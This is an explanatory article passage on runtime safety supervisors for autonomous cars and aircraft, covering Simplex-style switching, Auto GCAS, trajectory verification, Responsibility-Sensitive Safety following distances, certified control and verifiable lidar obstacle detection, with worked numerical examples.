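A filter automatically returns full control to the main system because its limit relaxes as the danger passes. A supervisor that switches to a backup controller needs a rule for when to switch back. In the original Simplex work, a main system that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone manually re-enabled it. This is safe, but it would leave a car stopped after a single mistake.

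Phan and colleagues give two rules for handing back control in their Neural Simplex design. The supervisor can simulate the main system for a number of steps and return control if no further switch would occur in that time, or it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the switching boundary. They used the distance rule on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and 32 distance sensors. At top speed, the fallback takes over when the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, which covers 0.2 m of braking, a 0.2 m safety distance and 1 cm for blind spots between sensors. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives slowly away. The main system gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, so it can't trigger another switch for at least four steps.

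Neural Simplex also retrains the main system while the fallback is in control. At each step, the software simulates what the main system would have done and penalises any command that would have left the recovery region. The supervisor had to switch to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the main system without the supervisor from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it did so in 8 and reached its target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller with obstacles in new places. The safety guarantee does not depend on this improvement.

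A supervisor that corrects mistakes during training without penalising them can keep the main system from learning to avoid them. In a related experiment on a simulated inverted pendulum, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable command and the network learned from the replacement. After training, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When the network was instead penalised for its own bad commands, it proposed none.

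Some fallbacks can't undo what the main system has already done. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The strongest fallback is to turn off the pump, which has no effect on insulin already in the body. The supervisor therefore has to simulate the patient's blood glucose with the pump off and reject an unsafe dose before the pump delivers it.

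### Enlarging the recovery region during operation

A supervisor can use only the part of the recovery region that engineers have proved safe, which is often much smaller than the true region. Proof tools for complicated machines overestimate the reachable set at each step, and the errors build up. Suppose the tools had proved only that the example car can stop within 25 m when travelling at 15 m/s. At that speed, the supervisor would brake needlessly at any gap between 18.75 m and 25 m.

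Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, let the supervisor extend the proof while the system runs. When the main system proposes a command that leads outside the known region, the supervisor computes what the fallback would do from there. If the car would be at 22 m, the calculation would show it stopping 3.25 m short of the pedestrian. The supervisor then adds that state, and those the car would pass through before stopping, to the recovery region, and the main system can use them from then on. The proof still holds because each added state leads back to one already known to be safe, or into a new set of states that the fallback never leaves.

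If the fallback would not be safe from the new state, the software can try to repair it. It searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region, checks the sequence in the same way, and adds it to the fallback.

The group tested this on simulated racing cars at Spielberg and Silverstone. Most extensions came in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 each. To make each proof more reusable, the software verified a small area around the new state. Larger areas needed fewer proofs but failed more often. Over seven and a half laps, quadrupling the area cut extensions from 2,945 to 803, but the fallback had to act 268 times instead of 123.

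On a desktop computer, an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. An extension took less than a second, but a car at 15 m/s could travel up to 15 m in that time, so a real supervisor might have to use the fallback first and add the proof later, which the method allows. Repairs are far slower. Ten laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, and the group recommends making repairs in a simulator before deployment. A bigger limitation is that the simulated car could change speed instantly. It therefore had no braking distance, which is the main difficulty in the pedestrian example, and the results are better evidence that the method works than that it would be useful on a road car.

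### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot, is the best-documented supervisor of this kind in service. It switches from the pilot's commands to a recovery maneuver, and it finds the edge of the recovery region by simulation. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position. The software predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began immediately. When that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain, the system rolls the F-16's wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

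Avoiding needless interventions shaped the design as much as avoiding the ground. Hobbs and colleagues list the priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers measured the "time available" before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. In the 1995 study of pilots' timing, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds. The study led to a limit of 1.5 seconds, and a recovery that starts with less time available than that does not count as a nuisance. The F-16 over Arizona was falling at more than 900 feet per second, and at that rate it would fall about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

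Pilots who want to fly low can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection. The system also does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre, or if a component it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti Collision Software Integrated into First F 35s* (2019) credited the system with saving eight F-16 pilots since 2014. Defence Blog reported that the company's count had reached ten pilots and nine F-16s by May 2020, and that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carried the system. The potential benefit is large, since Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

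Counting saves requires judging whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system, and the judges don't always agree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with F-22s, which carry a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. A list of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, such a list is much stronger evidence than a simulation, and the Arizona recovery is hard to explain as anything other than a save.

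### What the last check can't see

The strongest argument for checking commands is that the supervisor can reject a bad one whatever its cause. For example, it rejects an unsafe command to accelerate whether the command came from a planning bug, a corrupted message or a badly trained network. In the microgrid study, the supervisor kept the simulated system safe even when attacks fed the neural controllers deliberately misleading inputs. A command check also works on a single network that maps pixels directly to steering and braking, where there may be no object list or trajectory to inspect.

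But a filter is as vulnerable as a switch to a wrong braking figure. On the slippery road from the earlier example, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a car at 15 m/s with a gap of 40 m has 2.5 m to spare instead of 21.25 m. With *α* = 1 it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, but a filter still set for a dry road would let it accelerate at 2.5 m/s². Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst plausible braking, but then the car drives as cautiously on dry roads as on slippery ones.

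The guarantee also depends on the estimate of where everything is, and errors in that estimate can make even a correct check fail. Auto GCAS has an unusually easy version of this problem, because mountains don't move and the Air Force can map them in advance. A car has to detect pedestrians as it drives. Auto GCAS's success in fighter jets is therefore strong evidence that pilots can accept automatic intervention, but weaker evidence that a command check would protect people on a street.

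Even with a perfect estimate, avoiding one danger can create another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a drone that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One modular design deals with the more critical danger first, so the drone may cross the boundary while it climbs. Similarly, emergency braking can cause a collision from behind when a lorry is following closely. The supervisor can handle both dangers together only if it receives information about both, and each additional input makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

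Some dangers also become visible only when it is too late for any command to avoid them. Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 m ahead of the car. At 15 m/s, the car is already outside its recovery region when she appears, and even under full braking it hits her at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 13.4 m/s or less when she stepped out. A command check that considers only visible obstacles would not slow the car beforehand. To do that, a supervisor must check further along the intended path and allow for what might be behind the van.

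## How are planned trajectories checked?

A supervisor that checks plans receives the car's intended movement for the next several seconds, before the controller has turned any of it into commands. If the plan would take the car past a parked van too fast, the supervisor can reject it while the car still has room to slow down. But the supervisor also has to allow for whatever other road users might do in those seconds.

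### From trajectory to verdict

A planner might send a 5 s trajectory with a point every 0.25 s that gives the car's position, speed, acceleration and direction. The supervisor checks that the trajectory starts close to the car's actual position, because a plan that starts two metres to the left is useless even if it looks safe.

The supervisor then tests whether the car can physically follow the plan. No turn may be tighter than the steering allows, and no acceleration or braking may exceed what the car can deliver. The tyres also have to supply the total force, and they share their grip between braking and turning. At speed *v* on a bend of radius *r*, a car accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. If it speeds up or brakes at *u* at the same time, then on a flat road it needs

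√(*u*² + (*v*²/*r*)²) ≤ *μg*

where *μ* is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose *μg* is 7 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² is within the limit, and so is taking a 50 m bend at 15 m/s, which needs 4.5 m/s². Doing both at once needs 7.5 m/s², and the car would slide.

Next, the supervisor works out where other road users could be. Planners often use each road user's most likely path, but a supervisor that has to guarantee safety needs the occupancy set, which contains every place a road user could occupy at a given moment. The set depends on the limits assumed for each road user's motion. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) limits a pedestrian's acceleration to 0.6 m/s² and speed to 2 m/s. Under those limits, and without assuming that the pedestrian obeys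 traffic rules, a pedestrian who is standing still could move up to 0.3 m in 1 s, 1.2 m in 2 s and 6.7 m in 5 s.

For each time interval, the supervisor compares the space the car would fill with the occupancy sets for the same interval. The times must match because a car can safely drive over a spot that a pedestrian couldn't reach until a second later. If nothing overlaps, a collision is impossible as long as everyone stays within the assumed limits. Althoff and Dolan applied this test in drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

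A trajectory can pass all of these tests and still end with the car travelling at 15 m/s a few metres from a wall. The supervisor therefore has to confirm that the trajectory ends inside the recovery region, from which the car can reach a safe stop. Engineers usually do this by attaching a second trajectory, called a fail-safe trajectory, that brings the car to a stop in a safe place.

Designs differ on which component produces the fail-safe trajectory. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour must supply both a planned and a fail-safe trajectory. One verifier checks the planned trajectory against vehicle limits and traffic rules, and another checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids all worst-case occupancies. This keeps the supervisor simple, because checking a trajectory is easier than finding one. Pek and Althoff's verification layer computes the fail-safe trajectory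 itself, so it works with planners that don't supply one, but this means more software must be trustworthy.

### How far behind the car in front?

When one car follows another, a formula can replace much of the occupancy calculation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, introduced the formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules about following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoidable accidents.

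The following rule assumes that the lead car may brake hard at any moment, and that the car behind may even accelerate before it responds. The smallest safe gap is

*d*min = *vρ* + ½*cρ*² + (*v* + *cρ*)²/2*a* − *w*²/2*b*

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- *d*min: the gap between the front of the following car and the back of the lead car
- *v*: the following car's speed
- *w*: the lead car's speed
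- *ρ*: the following car's response time
- *c*: the most the following car might accelerate during the response time
- *a*: the least it will brake afterwards, which is the assured braking from the earlier examples
- *b*: the hardest the lead car is assumed to brake

The first two terms add up to the distance the following car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

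Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The following car responds in 0.5 s, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Then

*d*min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 − 14.06 ≈ 15.0 m

If the response took 1 s, the required gap would be 26.0 m.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop. This is enough because the lead car brakes harder than the car behind. After their speeds become equal, the lead car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

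RSS also specifies what the following car must do when the gap becomes too small. The car may accelerate at up to *c* during the response time, and must then brake at *a* or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than *b*. With several cars nearby, the supervisor can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each and apply the strictest.

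*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. It treats the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop and change gear to switch between them. Hasuo (2022), *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as a method of driving.

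RSS's guarantee is about blame. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It can't rule out every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can't prevent all of them from hitting it. This is a sensible goal for a manufacturer or a court, but it gives passengers less assurance than a guarantee against collisions would.

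### Fail-safe trajectories in practice

Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that engineers can't verify every traffic scenario in advance, so the car should verify each trajectory as it drives. Pek and Althoff's later method accepts a trajectory from any planner and finds the last moment at which the car could still leave it and reach a safe state. It keeps the trajectory up to that moment and attaches a fail-safe trajectory from there.

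The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and may drive only along trajectories that the supervisor has verified in this way. In each planning cycle, a newly verified trajectory replaces the old one. If verification fails, the car continues along the previous trajectory, including its fail-safe ending. Each cycle therefore starts with a safe option available, as with the recovery region.

The team tested this with a BMW 7 Series in 127 driving experiments. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane. The fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW just short of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW swerved around a pedestrian whose movement was also simulated, then stopped. Verification took 13, 26 and 23 ms in these three scenarios.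 The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments, but the team could include only fairly simple traffic scenarios.

To study denser traffic, they recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich in March 2019. Afterwards, they ran the supervisor on the recordings, treating the driver's current inputs as the planned trajectory. They report the trip with the most interventions. The supervisor made 6,157 verification attempts on that trip and rejected 101, or 1.6%. After reviewing each rejection by hand, the team judged 47 justified and 54 needless:

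| Cause of rejection | Number | Team's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Needless |
| Software failed to find an existing fail-safe trajectory | 14 | Needless |
| Vehicle driving off the mapped area | 7 | Needless |

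The 18 uncertain cases could arguably be counted either way, because a supervisor that can't determine whether a situation is safe may stop the car unnecessarily. On average, prediction took 20.1 ms and fail-safe planning took 16.1 ms. A car at 15 m/s travels 0.54 m in the combined time of about 36 ms.

The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice, which seems optimistic. The supervisor never controlled the car in this study, so the results don't show how following drivers would react to its braking.

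*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) adds simulations based on real-world data, including urban accident hotspots, and user studies with an adaptive cruise control system. The user studies suggest that the safety layer makes passengers feel safer and more comfortable. *SanDRA* (2025) applied the same approach to a large language model that makes driving decisions. It checks likely trajectories against traffic rules, uses occupancy sets to rule out collisions, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel.

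### Worst-case predictions and overcautious driving

If a supervisor allowed for every physically possible movement over 5 s, a car could hardly drive in a city, because a pedestrian on the pavement might step into the road or an oncoming car might swerve across the centre line. Pek and Althoff reduce this problem by predicting mainly legal movements and by requiring only the next stretch of a plan and its fail-safe ending to be safe.

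Suppose a pedestrian is standing 50 m ahead, 1.5 m to the side of the car's path. At 15 m/s, a 5 m long car needs 3.7 s to get past her. In that time she could walk 4 m, so the supervisor can't approve the whole plan. But the car needs only 18.75 m to stop, so the supervisor can approve the next stretch with a fail-safe stop attached. When the car is 28 m away, it can get past her in 2.2 s, just before she could reach its path. The supervisor can now approve the whole manoeuvre, so the car doesn't have to brake. If she had started walking earlier, the car would still have had room to stop.

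The result depends on the assumed limits. A child running at 3 m/s exceeds the assumed 2 m/s limit and could reach the car's path much sooner than the check allows for. A higher limit would cover the child but make the car slow down for more people who stay on the pavement.

The choice of fail-safe braking has a similar effect. Gentle braking is more comfortable, but the supervisor must predict further ahead, so the occupancy sets grow. The table uses the same pedestrian limits and a starting speed of 15 m/s.

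| Fail-safe braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | How far a standing pedestrian could move in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 18.75 m | 1.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 3.75 s | 28.1 m | 4.2 m |
| 2 m/s² | 7.5 s | 56.25 m | 11.7 m |

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Its planner also adjusts a rejected trajectory repeatedly, and falls back on the previous fail-safe trajectory only if none of the adjusted versions passes. Computing time can also cause caution, because a crowded street takes longer to analyse than an empty one. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff propose starting with a quick, coarse prediction that may reject safe plans, then refining it if time remains.

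RSS handles the problem through its parameters, which include how hard the lead car can brake. If that value is set to allow for an instant stop, the last term of the formula disappears and the required gap in the example grows from 15.0 m to 29.1 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this treats every car ahead as stationary and prevents a normal flow of traffic. But underestimating the lead car's braking is dangerous. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², a following car with a 15.0 m gap could hit it at 5.8 m/s (21 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the values, since a car cannot determine exactly how hard the one ahead can brake.

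Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules, which some drivers may not do. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness because it covers only legal movements by other road users. They say their prediction also adjusts when someone breaks a rule, but it can't adjust until the supervisor has seen the violation.

Hidden areas are harder still. If someone steps out from behind the parked van when the car is 1 m away, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 3.5 m/s (12 km/h) or less. Driving past any faster means assuming that nobody will step out.

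### The Munich supervisors

A group at the Technical University of Munich designed a supervisor to check more than collisions. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, went through each way the car interacts with its surroundings and asked what could go wrong. For an autonomous racing car, this gave them six requirements:

1. The car perceives all objects correctly.
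2. It does not cause a collision with any of them.
3. The trajectory matches the car's actual position.
4. The trajectory stays within the tyres' grip.
5. It stays within the car's steering, acceleration and braking limits.
6. It obeys the rules of the race.

The supervisor assumes that the first requirement is met and checks the others, using RSS for distances to moving cars. The planner sends both a driving trajectory and an emergency trajectory that ends at a standstill. If either fails a check, the car follows the last emergency trajectory that passed.

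The group tested the supervisor in 32 simulated critical scenarios, some with injected faults such as a trajectory that exceeded the available grip. It classified all of them correctly, but the tests were lenient. For moving cars, an alarm counted as correct if it came between another car entering the vehicle's braking distance and the last moment when full braking could prevent a crash, a window the group acknowledges was generous.

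In one scenario, another car overtook the racing car, cut in and caused a crash. The distance between them fell below the RSS limit twice. The supervisor raised no alarm the first time because the racing car was slightly ahead and the car behind would have been at fault under race rules. It raised an alarm the second time. It never raised an alarm on logged data from a real racing car, which the group expected because the driving was stable and kept wide margins. For the same reason, this result is weak evidence about needless interventions in close racing. The group reports no run times.

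*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025), a successor that concentrates on timing, describes a supervisor that runs on a separate real-time processor. The supervisor checks acceleration, the sharpness of turns, and how quickly the car would have to steer and rotate. It also calculates a score that penalises implausible plans, such as those that stray far from the intended route. A "time safeguard" reports a fault if no valid trajectory arrives within a set time, because even a good plan becomes dangerous when the car follows it for too long. The paper cites 100 ms as a benchmark for a car's maximum response time. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time.

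On an 800 MHz ARM processor, each check took 1.10 ms on average and 1.20 ms at most. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 ms but once took 1.53 ms. For a supervisor, the slowest check matters more than the average, so the slower processor was the better choice. Delays in delivering messages to the supervisor varied more than the check times, and the group has not yet fixed this.

These run times can't fairly be compared with Pek and Althoff's 36 ms, because the 2025 prototype does not check for collisions. The group left out a full collision check because the processor has limited computing power, and plans to add a simpler one. The prototype has no fallback yet, and the group tested it only on prerecorded trajectories. It detected gaps deliberately introduced between messages, but could only log warnings. The results show that basic checks can run predictably on automotive hardware,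 but the collision check, which needs the most computation, has not been tested there.

### Compared with checking commands

The extra warning from a plan check allows better fallbacks than hard braking, such as swerving. By Pek and Althoff's formula, a car that can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² needs √(2 × 3.5/6) ≈ 1.08 s to move across a 3.5 m lane, ignoring any steering delay. At 15 m/s it travels 16.2 m in that time, less than the 18.75 m it needs to stop. At that speed, a car 18 m from a pedestrian is therefore inside the recovery region only if it can swerve. The advantage grows with speed, because braking distance increases with the square of speed, while swerving distance increases only in proportion to speed. At 30 m/s, the car needs 75 m to stop but only 32 m to swerve.

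Swerving is safe only if the next lane is clear, so the supervisor needs reliable information about more of the road. A plan check depends on predictions about everyone who might enter the car's path, while a command check can often work with little more than the gap ahead and the car's speed.

A plan check also can't stop a faulty controller from accelerating when the approved trajectory calls for braking. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging obstacles to allow for small deviations, but this helps only while the controller roughly follows the plan. Each new trajectory must start near the car's actual position, which may eventually expose the fault. By then the car has left its verified path, and the same faulty controller has to carry out any fail-safe trajectory the supervisor selects.

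## Can the supervisor rely on the main system's perception?

Plan checks and command checks usually rely on the main system's object list, so they miss a pedestrian who isn't on it. Engineers can give the supervisor its own perception instead, but recognising everything important is likely to require another large neural network, which they can't verify either. They could use perception simple enough to verify, but it is likely to miss obstacles or react to harmless ones.

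*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes that involved automated driving and have public investigation reports. In three of them, the software did not detect an object in the car's path. The objects were a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier). In the fourth, the software classified a pedestrian so inconsistently that it ignored them. These failures were not necessarily the whole cause of each crash.

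Engineers can also set a formal limit on perception errors, called a perception contract, and prove that the rest of the system is safe if errors stay within that limit. But someone still has to show that they do.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional supervisor for an autonomous car can't have all three of the properties it needs:

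- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk, so it makes no needless interventions.
- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions. Making a collision less severe is not enough if the supervisor could have prevented it.

A supervisor is easy to build if it doesn't have to be verifiable, sensitive and tolerant all at once. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. To be both sensitive and tolerant, a supervisor has to tell real obstacles from harmless sensor readings, and Jackson and colleagues think this takes perception too complex to verify.

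For example, a lidar's light reflects off falling snowflakes. A simple supervisor might brake when more than 10% of the lidar points ahead are close, but it would miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snow on an empty road. An algorithm that separates snowflakes from obstacles could solve this, but engineers would have to verify it.

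Existing systems fit the pattern. Automatic emergency braking often uses radar and is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of distance rules, can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception, but that perception is too complex to verify.

This argument rests on examples rather than proof, and all three properties are matters of degree. It is most convincing for cameras, because nobody has a simple rule for finding a pedestrian in an image. Lidar measures distance directly, so simple geometry can handle more of the perception.

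### Certified control: checking the main system's evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose to keep perception out of the supervisor altogether. In their design, the main system attaches a certificate to every action it proposes. The certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings, such as the position of the lane lines. The supervisor checks the evidence and blocks the action if it is not good enough. As in Sha's sorting example, this works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

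The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which ones to send but can't alter or invent any. Each lidar point is evidence that the straight line from the sensor to that point is clear, so a faulty main system that leaves points out only weakens the evidence that driving on is safe.

Suppose the car in the running example proposes to continue at 15 m/s, with a stopping distance of 18.75 m. The supervisor makes three checks on the lidar points in the certificate:

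- **Distance:** no point is closer than 18.75 m.
- **Spread:** the points cover the lane from side to side and from top to bottom.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit, say 0.3 m.

Covering a lane 3.5 m wide takes about a dozen points in each row. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide is wider than the gaps between points, so if she were less than 18.75 m away, at least one beam would hit her and that point would fail the distance check.

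In snow, the main system can use any algorithm, however complicated, to remove the points that come from snowflakes. If the snow is sparse enough, the remaining points still pass the density check. If the algorithm mistakes the pedestrian for snow and removes her points, it leaves a gap of at least 0.5 m and the supervisor rejects the certificate.

The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The supervisor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear, which shows some tolerance. The team then modified the main system so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, using plastic cables as fallen branches. The supervisor rejected those certificates, which shows some sensitivity. The paper's evaluation appears to swap these two labels. The team doesn't report the number of trials. Because the car's speed measurements were too inaccurate, the supervisor always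 assumed the car was at top speed.

The supervisor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the main system that produced the certificates. The team wrote only 98 of those 2,162 lines, and the rest came from general-purpose libraries. The comparison is still reasonable, because a supervisor that filtered snow in the same way would need the libraries too, and engineers would have to trust them. The trusted base also includes the lidar, the low-level controller and the actuators, in addition to the supervisor's 32 lines.

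Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the checks correctly. They also proved that any obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps must contain at least one of the points. An automated solver confirmed the underlying geometry for rows of up to about 100 points.

The proofs leave some practical questions open. The code takes the stopping distance, the lane edges and the permitted gaps as given. A deployed supervisor would have to get these from a trusted source, or a faulty main system could pass the distance check by understating the stopping distance. The lidar test also left out the signatures. In separate timing tests, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 ms with a shared secret and 506 ms with RSA, a common public-key method. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 2 cm in 1.4 ms and 7.6 m in 506 ms.

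A valid certificate doesn't rule out every obstacle. A thin pole can stand between the points, and someone beside the lane can step into it a moment later. The supervisor also can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Because the main system has to produce the evidence, a bug in that system can stop the car on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this becomes a problem when stopping is risky.

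Camera data is harder to check because a pixel doesn't show that any space is clear. For lane detection, the team's certificate contains the camera image and the proposed lane lines. The supervisor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recordings from cars running openpilot, an open-source driving system, it caught several lane-detection errors. It also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or other cars hid them. Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 2.7 m.

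A line can also pass the image checks without being on the road. Jackson and colleagues cite a video in which a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. They designed a certificate that adds lidar points to show the lines lie on the ground. It correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform that looked like a lane line in the camera image. But the supervisor had to accept the main system's estimate of where the ground was, which put that part of perception back in the trusted base.

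Certified control also needs a main system that can produce evidence to justify its actions. A network that maps pixels directly to steering may be unable to produce any, and Jackson and colleagues regard this as an essential limitation.

### Perception Simplex: a detector with a proven range

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a design, first called Synergistic Redundancy, in which the supervisor has its own perception that only has to detect obstacles. A lidar detector runs alongside the main system, and the supervisor stops the car if the detector finds an obstacle that the main system has missed and the car might hit.

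Like the delivery vehicle's lidar check, the detector doesn't have to classify anything. It needs only the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. If the detector underestimates the distance, the car brakes early, but if it overestimates the distance, the car may hit the obstacle. The team therefore needs a strict limit only on how much the detector can overestimate.

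They chose an existing algorithm, Depth Clustering. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. On a flat road, each beam lands a little further away than the one below it, so a line between neighbouring points is level. The line rises where a beam hits an obstacle. The algorithm treats a point as part of an obstacle if the line's angle changes by more than a threshold, which they set at 10°.

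The proof is short when two neighbouring beams hit the same upright surface. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle rises at an angle *θ*, and the line between the two points on the obstacle rises at 90°. The angle therefore changes first by *θ* and then by 90° − *θ*. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

Beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. The team summarises this with a straight line. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

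*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For one lidar, with distances in metres, they are *k* = 0.037 and *b* = −0.034.

This bound also limits how fast the car can safely drive. Rearranged, it says that detection is guaranteed within a distance of (*y* − *b*)/*k*. With a total delay *t* before full braking and an assured braking of *a*, the car can stop within that distance only if

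*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ (*y* − *b*)/*k*

Solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

*v*max = *a*(√(*t*² + 2(*y* − *b*)/*ka*) − *t*)

The table uses a delay of 0.5 s and the usual assured braking of 6 m/s². A real calculation would also subtract the distance between the lidar and the front bumper.

| Shortest obstacle the guarantee must cover | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
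| 0.25 m | 7.7 m | 7.1 m/s (25 km/h) |
| 0.5 m | 14.4 m | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |
| 1 m | 27.9 m | 15.6 m/s (56 km/h) |
| 1.7 m | 46.9 m | 20.9 m/s (75 km/h) |

At 15 m/s the car needs 26.25 m to stop, and at that distance the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 94 cm tall. That includes a standing adult but not someone lying in the road, though the detector may still find them.

The guarantee holds only if every beam returns a signal from the first solid object it meets, which rules out smoke, heavy rain and very reflective or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For one of the team's lidars, the required width at 75 m is less than 18 cm. Finally, at least one beam must land on the road in front of the obstacle. The nearest point where a beam reaches the road is 3.9 m or 6.7 m from the lidar in the team's two setups, so closer obstacles need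 extra sensors mounted lower down. The team extends the analysis to leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, slopes and measurement noise.

As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A 75 m range would fall to 7.5 m in haze, which limits the car to about 7 m/s. In dense fog it would fall to 75 cm. The lidar sits more than 2 m above the road, so its beams wouldn't reach the ground.

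Bansal and colleagues tested the detector from *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. They selected 16 clear-weather scenes at random and left out obstacles closer than 6.7 m. Of the remaining obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk. A detection counted only if it overestimated the distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% and covered at least 75% of the obstacle's width. An automatic comparison found 7,402 detections and 163 possible misses. The team examined the possible misses by hand and judged that none was real. In 153 cases, the human-drawn label was larger than the obstacle or out of place, and in the other 10, the detector had split one vehicle into two.

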